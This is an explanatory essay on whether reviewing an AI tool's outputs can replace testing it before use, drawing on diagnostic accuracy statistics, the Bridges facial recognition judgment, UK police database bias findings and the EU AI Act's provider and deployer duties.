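# Professional duties to assess an AI tool's reliability before using it

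## Checking a tool before use and checking its outputs afterwards

Professionals who use artificial intelligence, such as police officers, doctors, lawyers, bankers, recruiters and civil servants, often have a duty to find out how reliable a tool is before they depend on it. The duty may come from a statute, a regulator or a professional body, and its content varies. Many rules instead require *human oversight*, meaning that people can understand, monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. An organisation may try to satisfy such a rule simply by having someone review the tool's outputs. Whether this review can replace testing the tool depends on which errors each kind of check can find.

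*Pre-use assessment* means checking whether a tool is dependable enough for a given task before relying on it. *Output review* means that a person checks individual results after the tool has produced them. A cook with a meat thermometer can do both. Dipping the probe in boiling water to see whether it reads 100°C is a pre-use assessment, and if it reads 94°C, the cook has learned something about how reliable it will be for every later roast. Cutting into a chicken to see whether the meat is raw is output review. It checks the result for that chicken only, and it works only because the cook has evidence other than the thermometer, which rereading the display would not provide.

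Two further terms, *provider* and *deployer*, come from the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The firm that sells a diagnostic program is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. Yorke points out in *Beyond accuracy* (2026) that a public body may be both if it builds its own classifier on a model it bought. The provider usually holds the training data and the original test results, while the deployer knows the patients, suspects or applicants it will use the tool on.

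### What a pre-use assessment can examine

*Training data* are the examples from which a model learned. An assessor can ask who and what is in them, and how old they are, because a model may do badly on whatever its examples left out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, with fatal results. Its training data had too few examples of such lighting and obstacles. Data can also be too old. A model that learned only from chest X-rays taken before 2020, for example, had no images of COVID-19 to learn from.

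Deployers often cannot get information about a tool's training data. *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories*, a review of 22 studies, found no retrievable information on the training set for four of them. Even a full description of the data gives the assessor only reason to suspect a problem, not a measure of its size. Better data are not always enough either. Tuberculosis in people with advanced HIV can look atypical on an X-ray or resemble another infection, and Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Beyond overall accuracy* that including more such patients in the training data would not by itself make the disease distinguishable.

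An assessor can measure a tool's reliability by its error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tool detects, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.) To count errors, an assessor needs a *reference standard*, the set of answers treated as correct, and the choice of standard can change the result. Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites*, tested an AI microscope on 190 patients at two clinics in rural Sudan. A genetic test found malaria in 112 of them, and expert microscopists found it in 100. An assessor who used the microscopists' readings as the reference standard would have counted the other twelve patients as malaria-free, and would have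 recorded a false positive whenever the device flagged one of them.

Sometimes nobody learns the right answer for part of the population. In the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven of the 13 studies used a cancer registry to follow up women whom screening had cleared, so missed cancers could go uncounted in the other six. Similarly, in bail decisions, a court cannot observe whether a defendant it jailed would have reoffended if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most.

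An average can also hide large differences between groups. Chen and colleagues report figures from South Africa for qXR, a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. At the same cut-off, it wrongly flagged about 13% of people who had never had the disease and about 63% of those who had had it before, probably because old scars resemble active illness. A clinic with many former tuberculosis patients would learn little from the overall figure.

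*Validity* is whether a tool measures or predicts what people use it to measure or predict. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes the standard example from earlier research on American programs that select patients for extra care. Many of the models behind these programs used predicted cost to stand for need. Patients with poorer access to care have lower costs than others with equal needs, and in one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Such a model could predict costs almost perfectly, and an assessor who checked it against later costs would find hardly any errors, because the check also treats cost as need. A nurse who reviewed the selected patients one by one would probably not notice the fault either, because they are expensive patients and many of them are ill. To find it, someone has to check whether the score represents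 need or only cost.

In everyday use, a tool's "reliability" means how far people can depend on its outputs for a given task. Measurement theorists use the word more narrowly, for whether a tool gives the same answer when the same input is repeated, a property better called *consistency*. Jacobs and Wallach mention a statistical model that lacked consistency, scoring an experienced New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A consistent tool can still be wrong, like a thermometer that always reads six degrees low.

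### What a reviewer of flagged cases never meets

Suppose a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% screens 10,000 people, 200 of whom have the condition it looks for. It detects 180 of the 200 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 people who do not have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
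| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 180 out of 670, or 27%. Most people expect a much higher figure from a tool with 90% sensitivity, and medical training does not reliably prevent this mistake. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians a series of such problems, and 80% got the one on prostate cancer wrong. The problems used percentages, and earlier research found that people do better with counts like those in the table.

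If a reviewer who never errs examines each of the 670 flagged people, all 490 false alarms disappear. The 20 missed cases stay missed because the reviewer never sees their files, so the sensitivity of the tool and reviewer together is still 90%. A reviewer who sometimes dismisses a true case will lower it. Nearly the same thing happened in the Sudanese clinics, where operators reviewed only the results that the microscope had marked as suspected malaria. Abdel Hamid and colleagues found that false alarms fell from 26 to 3, while missed infections rose from 10 to 11.

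The reviewer could also check unflagged people, but this is slow. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-labelled data, points out that false alarms are easy to find because few items are flagged, whereas a random sample of unflagged items consists almost entirely of correct results. In the example, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged people are missed cases, or about one in 467. A reviewer who rechecked 500 unflagged people at random would expect to find about one missed case, and about a third of the time would find none.

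A tool is easier to assess before it goes into use, because the assessor can run it on people whose condition is already known. The assessor can also change the cut-off at that stage. Chen and colleagues cite a tuberculosis project in the Philippines in which raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of laboratory tests saved from roughly 25% to 42%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10%. Both are estimates, because most people whom the software cleared never had a laboratory test. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how many sick people will go without further checks, and careful review of the outputs afterwards does not change that.

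Patterns across many people are hard to see from a single file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system in which one module transcribes what applicants say and another evaluates them. Transcription errors are more common for certain applicants. The person handling one application can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently, but only someone monitoring the whole system can establish that the errors are more common in one group and stop the module.

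### What an average leaves open

Test results, in turn, cannot settle individual cases. A deployer can learn from the table that a flagged person has a 27% chance of having the condition, but not whether a particular person is one of the 180 who have it or one of the 490 who don't. Somebody has to examine that person to find out.

Different setups of the same AI tool can have similar average accuracy but give different answers in many individual cases. In Yorke's experiment, eight setups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, sorted 1,200 questions put to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Measured against human coders' labels, their accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, so a buyer comparing averages would have had little reason to prefer one setup to another. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. For example, five setups labelled a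 question about a women's refuge in financial crisis as law and crime, while three labelled it as social welfare. Agreement between setups was also weak evidence of correctness, since all eight gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had given a different one.

A deployer might have people review only the outputs for which the model's confidence is low. Yorke simulated such a rule with a fixed cut-off on the model's confidence score, and it would have sent reviewers 41.0% of the outputs under one setup and 0.9% under another. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since the procedure sometimes took the score from a point before the model's final answer, but a deployer could easily make the same mistake unknowingly. The rule for selecting outputs therefore needs testing before use as much as the model does.

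Checking a tool before use and checking its outputs afterwards are both harder for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, that thorough testing costs more than most deployers can afford, and that checking the finished output does not reliably expose errors. It proposes supervising the agent while it works. That may well be right for agents, but it doesn't give deployers a reason to skip the tests that are feasible.

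Output review also depends on the reviewer's willingness to disagree with the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists knew of it from aviation long before current AI, and experiments have since found it in radiologists and other professionals. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) names the bias and requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in education, asylum and criminal justice, to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that awareness is enough, because the causes include the design of the system and the organisation around the reviewer.

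The EDPS also warns that an organisation that relies on reviewers to catch errors may put less effort into testing, so human review can make the tool itself worse. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to do so. One case does not show how common the problem is, but organisations have a financial incentive to rely on reviewers they already employ rather than pay for more testing at the start.

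### How a test result goes out of date

An error rate applies to the population and the version of the tool on which it was measured. Even when a test's error rates stay fixed, the share of its positive results that are correct depends on how many people are infected. Hefter and colleagues repeat a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid COVID-19 test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, 2% of positive results are correct, compared with 81.6% if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected. In practice, the error rates can also change. Chen and colleagues report that among hospital patients in Lima, many of whom probably had other lung conditions, qXR kept a sensitivity of about 91% but wrongly flagged between 56% and 68% of people without tuberculosis.

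A software update can also change how a tool performs at a given cut-off. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a tuberculosis program on the X-rays of 2,708 people in Vietnam. The newer version was slightly better at ranking people with tuberculosis above those without it, but it also gave nearly everyone higher scores. At the cut-off that suited the old version, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. A clinic that installed the update and changed nothing else would have run 36.4% more laboratory tests and found 6.7% more tuberculosis. With a new cut-off, the two versions performed about equally well.

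Deployers can check a tool's reliability through *local validation*, which means testing it on their own population, data and workflow, and repeating the test when any of these or the software changes. This takes staff and time, and a small local sample leaves the true error rate very uncertain.

### Law, guidance and professional rules

The force of a duty to check an AI tool and its outputs depends on the kind of rule it comes from. Courts and public authorities can enforce binding law. Guidance sets out what a regulator expects or recommends. Departing from it is not in itself unlawful, but the organisation may have to explain why it did. Professional ethics rules bind the members of a profession, and the profession's own disciplinary bodies usually enforce them.

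Both binding law and guidance address human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act is binding, although an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The EDPS's checklist on human intervention (2026) is guidance. It recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight where a system puts people's rights at high risk, and allows lighter arrangements elsewhere.

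British police forces that use facial recognition are subject to statute and the courts, and employers in New York City must follow a city law on hiring tools. Bank supervisors have relied largely on guidance. Lawyers must follow their professional conduct rules, while hospitals and government departments are subject to a mixture of these.

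## Police facial recognition in Britain: the Bridges judgment and what followed

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events without finding out whether the software made more mistakes with one race or sex than another. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (August 2020), the Court of Appeal held that this failure was unlawful, even though an officer had looked at every match before the force acted on it. The judgment directly addresses whether reviewing a tool's output can replace assessing the tool before using it.

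### How the South Wales system worked

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of a system called AFR Locate. The force mounted cameras on vans and poles. Software called NeoFace Watch, from the Japanese company NEC, detected each face in the live footage, converted its features into numbers and compared them with the faces on a watchlist. The force drew up its watchlists for each event, mainly from custody photographs. They listed between 400 and 800 people, including suspects, people who had escaped from custody, and missing or vulnerable people.

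Each comparison produced a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold triggered an alert. Manufacturers generally suggest a threshold, but most systems let the police lower it, which causes more false alerts, or raise it, which causes more missed matches.

After an alert, an officer compared the two images and took no further action if they seemed to show different people. If the images seemed to match, officers nearby could speak to the person, or search or arrest them where they had the power to. On 21 December 2017, in a shopping street in Cardiff, the system produced ten alerts in eight hours. Eight were correct, and two of those led to arrests. The judgment records no intervention in one of the two false alerts, so the reviewing officer presumably accepted the other as a match.

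The software could scan 50 faces a second and may have scanned about 500,000 in 2017 and 2018. It immediately deleted the facial data of everyone who did not set off an alert. This protected the privacy of passers-by but left the force with no record of whom the software had scanned.

### A duty to find out

The *public sector equality duty*, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to certain aims, such as eliminating discrimination. Parliament introduced the first modern equality duty, on race, in 2000, after a 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence found institutional racism. That duty was meant to make authorities look for problems in advance, whether or not anyone could show that they had discriminated.

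Bridges lost in the lower court, which saw "an air of unreality" in this part of the claim because there was no evidence that NeoFace Watch was biased. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning was backwards. The duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking information it ought to consider, and a claimant can hardly be expected to produce information that the authority failed to collect.

The court took its principles from earlier cases. An authority must fulfil the duty in substance and with rigour, both before and while it considers a policy. The duty continues for as long as the policy does, and the authority cannot delegate it. The authority must also acquire any relevant material it lacks.

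Under these principles, the police had to consider how facial recognition might affect people of different races and sexes before they switched it on. They did not know whether the software misidentified some groups more often, which was plainly relevant, so they had to take reasonable steps to find out and could not leave the matter to NEC. The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, which satisfied the lower court, but it had never tried to establish, through its own tests or someone else's, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

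The lower court had also given the force credit for reviewing its deployments as the trial of the technology went on. The appeal judges replied that the duty is no less strict in a trial and that, if anything, getting the information matters more before or during one.

The duty depends on the context and "does not require the impossible", only reasonable steps to learn what the authority may not yet know. It governs the process of making a decision, so once an authority has rigorously considered the effects on equality, it decides how much weight to give them. A police force that tested its software, found some bias and adopted it anyway would not necessarily breach this duty, although other parts of the Equality Act forbid discrimination itself.

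The duty is also narrower than a general duty to check a tool's reliability, because it concerns differences between groups. Most alerts in the force's own figures were false, but the court did not treat that as a breach. Software that was equally bad at recognising everyone might raise few problems under section 149.

### Why the officers' review was not enough

The lower court had been impressed by what it called a "human failsafe". At least two people, one of them a police officer, had to decide to act on a match before anyone approached a member of the public. The Court of Appeal gave several reasons why this safeguard did not meet the duty.

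One of the court's reasons was that the duty concerns how an authority reaches its decision, so a safeguard in the resulting system was irrelevant to the duty. Taken literally, this seems too strong. A force considering how its cameras will affect Black people can surely take into account that an officer will check the matches. The better reading is probably that the officer's review can count as mitigation once the force knows what it has to mitigate.

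The judges also pointed out that people make mistakes, especially when identifying faces. In criminal trials, judges warn juries about this, particularly where the witness had never seen the person before. An officer comparing a passer-by with a custody photograph has usually never seen the person before either.

Their remaining and most persuasive reason is that checking matches did not give the force the information about bias in the software that Bridges had complained it lacked. Even officers who never made a mistake would have seen only the alerts, so the force would not have known whether the software was worse at recognising missing people from some ethnic groups.

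### What 290 alerts could not reveal

The force did have some statistics. One of its officers, PC Dominic Edgell, reviewed the alerts from deployments between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018, and concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 188 | 34% |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 102 | 18% |
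| All | 82 | 208 | 290 | 28% |

An alert for a woman was about half as likely to be correct as an alert for a man. Some of the false alerts for women came mainly from two faces on the watchlists. The supplier calls such people "lambs", meaning their features are so generic that the software matches them with many others. But the gap does not establish bias, because the positive predictive value, shown in the last column, would also be lower for women if fewer of the women walking past were on a watchlist.

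To compare false positive rates, the force needed to know how many men and women the cameras had scanned. Suppose they scanned 100,000 people who were not on any watchlist. The same false alerts could then lead to opposite conclusions:

| Crowd | False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 men, 50,000 women | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| 70,000 men, 30,000 women | 0.18% | 0.28% |

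Edgell's figures on ethnicity have the same problem. He classed 98% of the people in true alerts, and 98.5% of those in false ones, as "white north European". These similar percentages don't show that error rates were similar across ethnic groups, because they compare one set of alerts with another. Only about three of the 208 false alerts involved anyone else. If other ethnic groups made up 5% of the imaginary crowd, their false positive rate would be 0.06%, well below the 0.22% for white people. If they made up 1%, it would be 0.30%, higher than the 0.21% for white people. One more or one fewer false alert among these groups would also change their rate considerably.

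The force's lawyer said the force could not have the missing figures because the system deleted the data to protect privacy. The judges accepted this, but held that the software might still have a built-in bias, which "needs to be tested". If a privacy safeguard prevents a deployer from measuring errors during use, the deployer has more reason to measure them beforehand, on people whose identities it knows.

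### The confidential training data

Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence for Bridges. He explained that a system trained on too few people from some group may produce too many false alarms for that group or miss too many of its members. Anyone checking for bias would need to know at least how many men and women and how many people of each race the training data contained. South Wales Police apparently did not know what data NEC had used.

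Paul Roberts, who worked on facial recognition for NEC's British subsidiaries, replied that the training data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not give the data's exact make-up, size or sources, which he called commercially sensitive. Jain said this was not enough to rule out bias, though he acknowledged that without the data he could not say the software was biased.

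The Court of Appeal declined to decide between the two experts. It noted that the police had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit. The judges said that NEC's wish for confidentiality might be understandable, but that it did not enable a public authority to fulfil its own duty.

A force can test the software without details of the training data by running it on known faces and counting the errors for each group. This is better evidence than a description of the data. The judges seem to have assumed that testing would require those details, but they left room for this approach when they said that a force could satisfy itself directly or through independent verification. They did not say how much testing would be enough.

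Bridges won on two other grounds. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, which breached the right to private life, and its data protection assessment was deficient as a result. The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The judges said they hoped every force planning to use the technology would want to do everything reasonable to make sure it had no racial or gender bias.

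### Tests of the live systems

Forces have since relied on independent tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. NPL (2023) evaluated NEC's software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The evaluation covered live cameras, searches of stored images, and checks an officer makes with a phone.

Tests of this kind can supply what Edgell's figures lacked. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, which summarises a later NPL test of another company's software, defines two measures. The *true positive identification rate* is the share of passers-by on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies, and the *false positive identification rate* is the share of other passers-by whom it wrongly matches to someone on the list. Testers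 can calculate both for each group only if they know who walked past and who was on the list.

NEC's results depended on the threshold. At 0.60, the default and the Metropolitan Police's setting, the system recognised Black women somewhat less often than others, but ID Tech Wire reports that the difference was not statistically significant and was no larger than the effect of the surroundings. At 0.58 and below, the system falsely matched Black people more often than others, and the difference was statistically significant. It made one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64.

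The test cannot confirm ID Tech Wire's conclusion that the possibility of bias disappears completely at 0.64. If nobody sets off a false alert, the testers have no errors to compare between groups. By a common rule of thumb, if 3,000 people pass the camera without a false alert, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Among the 500,000 faces that South Wales Police may have scanned, that rate would mean 500 false alerts, and the test would not have shown which groups they affected.

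A result for one watchlist also may not hold for another, because each extra face on the list adds a chance of a false match. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested the Corsight system with watchlists of up to 180,000 images, far longer than those in Cardiff, and compared demographic groups at three thresholds.

According to Computer Weekly, the government has told a parliamentary committee that the problems in Bridges are solved and that independent testing means forces now satisfy the equality duty. Forces are in a better position than South Wales Police was in 2017. But each force has to fulfil the duty itself, and a central test helps only if the force uses the software much as the testers did. A force that lowered NEC's threshold from 0.60 to 0.58 would be using a system that the NPL had found to be biased.

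By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has audited several forces but does not repeat the laboratory's work. In its audit of the South Wales and Gwent forces, the ICO (2025) looked at matters such as staff training and data protection assessments, and explained that its audits do not examine the technology in detail. Its finding of a high level of assurance therefore concerns governance and provides little evidence about error rates.

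At least one force has acted on doubts about its software. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its live deployments before the regulator's audit because it had identified possible risks to accuracy and possible bias. A continuing duty should lead to pauses like this one, although it came after the force had put the system into use.

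### The Police National Database

Police forces also search stored photographs. An investigator can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an NPL test says forces and other agencies run about 25,000 such searches a month. A trained operator looks at the possible matches and passes any that seem right to an investigating officer, who looks again and considers the other evidence.

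The Home Office added facial recognition to the database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, the year after the Bridges judgment. Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describes Home Office tests from 2022. The new version returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one but produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied by race. The Home Office commissioned independent testing in the winter of 2023. By then forces had been using the upgraded software for about two years, whereas Bridges requires an authority to consider equality before adopting a policy.

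The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. At the setting the police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person's photograph was in the database. It did much worse when the person was not in the database. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the false positive rates at one setting as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

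If police ran 10,000 searches for white suspects who had no photograph in the database, they could expect about four to return someone else's face. For Black suspects, the figure would be 550. The risk falls on the people in the returned photographs, whom the police once detained but who have nothing to do with the crime. An investigator who knew only that the software found the right person 99% of the time would not have known about this risk or the racial disparity.

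Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold for a match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

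At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches producing any result. The complaint is a serious one, because the lost results surely included some genuine suspects. But the figures do not show how many, because they count correct and incorrect matches together. To choose a threshold sensibly, the police needed to know how many true matches each setting would lose and how many false ones it would prevent in each group.

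Whether the reversal was lawful is a harder question than the one in Bridges, because South Wales Police had not looked for bias, whereas the police chiefs knew about it and decided that the leads outweighed it. Under the equality duty, an authority that has considered the matter rigorously can decide for itself how much weight to give it. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

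The public learned of the results on 4 December 2025. The ICO had heard about the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO expressed disappointment at learning so late, since it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

A more recent version of the software might have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had released version 5.9 by 2025. American government tests showed that the company had reduced errors since 2018 for older West African women, the group with the worst results.

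### The Home Office's reply

The government's main answer was that people review the tool's results. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that people were involved at every step and that nothing further would happen unless trained officers had carefully reviewed the results. The department's summary of the test says that these manual safeguards had always existed and reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. The police reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments.

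This is a better argument than the one that failed in Bridges, because the Home Office now had test results and explained how it would deal with them. It still needs evidence that reviewers are good enough at rejecting false matches. The NPL measured the algorithm's performance, not how often operators reject its false matches. Spotting a false match is also difficult, because the software has searched millions of photographs for the faces most like the suspect's. Experiments on human reviewers, in policing and other fields, give some reason for caution.

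If operators rejected 95% of false matches, whatever the suspect's race, they would prevent many mistakes but leave the ratio of false matches between Black and white suspects unchanged. Out of 100,000 searches for white suspects who are not in the database, about two would still end in a false match, compared with about 275 out of 100,000 for Black suspects. To reduce that disparity, operators would have to be better at rejecting false matches of Black people than of white people, or the police would have to change the threshold or the software.

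According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, which is some evidence in favour of the safeguards. However, nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match, and a force may not always find out that it has made a mistake. In a statement on the findings, the APCC (2025), the association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", as Quinn reports.

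### Thompson and Carlo

The next major court case did not concern the equality duty. It arose from an incident near London Bridge on 23 February 2024, when a live facial recognition system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with an image of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Brothers can look alike, so a human reviewer could easily make the same error as the software.

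Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition and lost in April 2026. According to the press summary of the High Court's judgment in *The King (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the case concerned a revised policy that the force adopted in September 2024, after it had stopped Thompson. The claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use the cameras, in breach of the rights to private life, free expression and assembly.

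The judges disagreed and found that the policy's rules made it materially different from the one in Bridges. The policy allows live facial recognition in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be at a particular place. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments.

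The claimants did not bring a separate challenge under the public sector equality duty. They raised concerns about the effect on ethnic minorities, but the High Court was not persuaded on the evidence before it that these made the policy unlawful. It did not decide whether the Metropolitan Police had tested its software adequately. The reasoning in Bridges on the duty to seek information about bias therefore still stands, and it binds the High Court because it comes from a higher court.

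### The inspection, the new algorithm and the planned law

When the Home Office published the test results, it also asked the police inspectorate to examine searches of the database, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-matching software, discusses what inspectors had found by November about 291,341 police searches, nearly a year's worth at the rate the Home Office gave. The article advises police to look for other evidence, have a second trained person check the match, and write the checks down. A written record would at least let a force count how often its operators accept or reject the software's suggestions, and for whom. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that the ICO had also urged forces in August to follow its recommendations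 on data governance.

Idemia supplies the replacement for the Cognitec software. The Home Office first compared the bidders' products in its own test environment, and this time the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the algorithm before forces began to use it in the new national service. The NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) is therefore much closer to the assessment that Bridges called for.

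The rollout has been slow. In December 2025 the Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that the algorithm will be available to forces from next year and describes it as proven to be "without bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test makes a narrower claim, that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate and its performance does not vary significantly between groups. It also says that the recommended settings will draw on the test results, and that the police may later consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". The police chiefs' reversal in 2024 was such a decision, so a good test result will protect people only while forces keep to the settings that produced it.

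Under proposals of November 2026, the government also plans to require law enforcement technologies to undergo rigorous independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if the force broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. The judges in Bridges had to derive a requirement to test from the equality duty, so an explicit one would be clearer.

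The bill has not yet reached Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge. He has also seen differences in how forces run live deployments. If those differences extend to thresholds or watchlists, a single national test will not be enough for every force.

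## The EU AI Act: what providers must test and what deployers must check

In Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that the police force using the software had to find out whether it was biased. The EU's AI Act places most of that work on the provider. A company that sells a high-risk system must test it and state the results in the instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system and monitor how it performs. No article plainly requires a deployer to check whether the provider's error rates are right, although some of the deployer's duties are hard to fulfil without examining those rates.

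### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, amended the Act to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

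The lawmakers justified the delay partly on the grounds that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, noted in May that three draft standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were open for public comment. Providers still had no agreed European method for measuring accuracy.

If a system is already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system counts as on the market once the first copy of the model is sold, so a company could buy a hiring tool in 2029 whose design has not changed since 2026, and neither the company nor the seller would owe the high-risk duties. A city that bought an equally old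 benefits tool would have until August 2030 to comply. Any buyer who wants the Act's protection should ask when the provider sold the first copy.

### What the provider must test

*Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. ("Validate" here means comparing and tuning versions of a model during development, not checking whether it measures the right thing.) The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any it finds.

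The provider's data practices must also cover its assumptions about what the data measure, which is a question of validity. The American patient-selection models used cost as a proxy for need, and their developers would have had to address that assumption before selling the models in the EU.

The data must also reflect the geographical and social setting in which people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. A provider that sells one tool to forty cities would struggle to collect representative data from each, so this duty reduces the risk that the tool will suit a particular city poorly, but does not remove it.

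Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum figure. That is reasonable, since the tolerable error rate for a tool depends on how its errors affect people. But it means the provider is the first to judge whether its own product is accurate enough.

For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the company has to confirm that judgement before the product goes on sale. The amended Act lists the types of system that outside bodies can seek approval to assess, and the only Annex III systems on the list are biometric ones. The provider of a benefits, hiring or credit tool assesses its own product, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark. A buyer should therefore not take the mark to mean that an independent laboratory has measured the tool's errors, as the National Physical Laboratory did for the British police.

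Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Before the product goes on sale, the provider must build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a safeguard much like the one in South Wales. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

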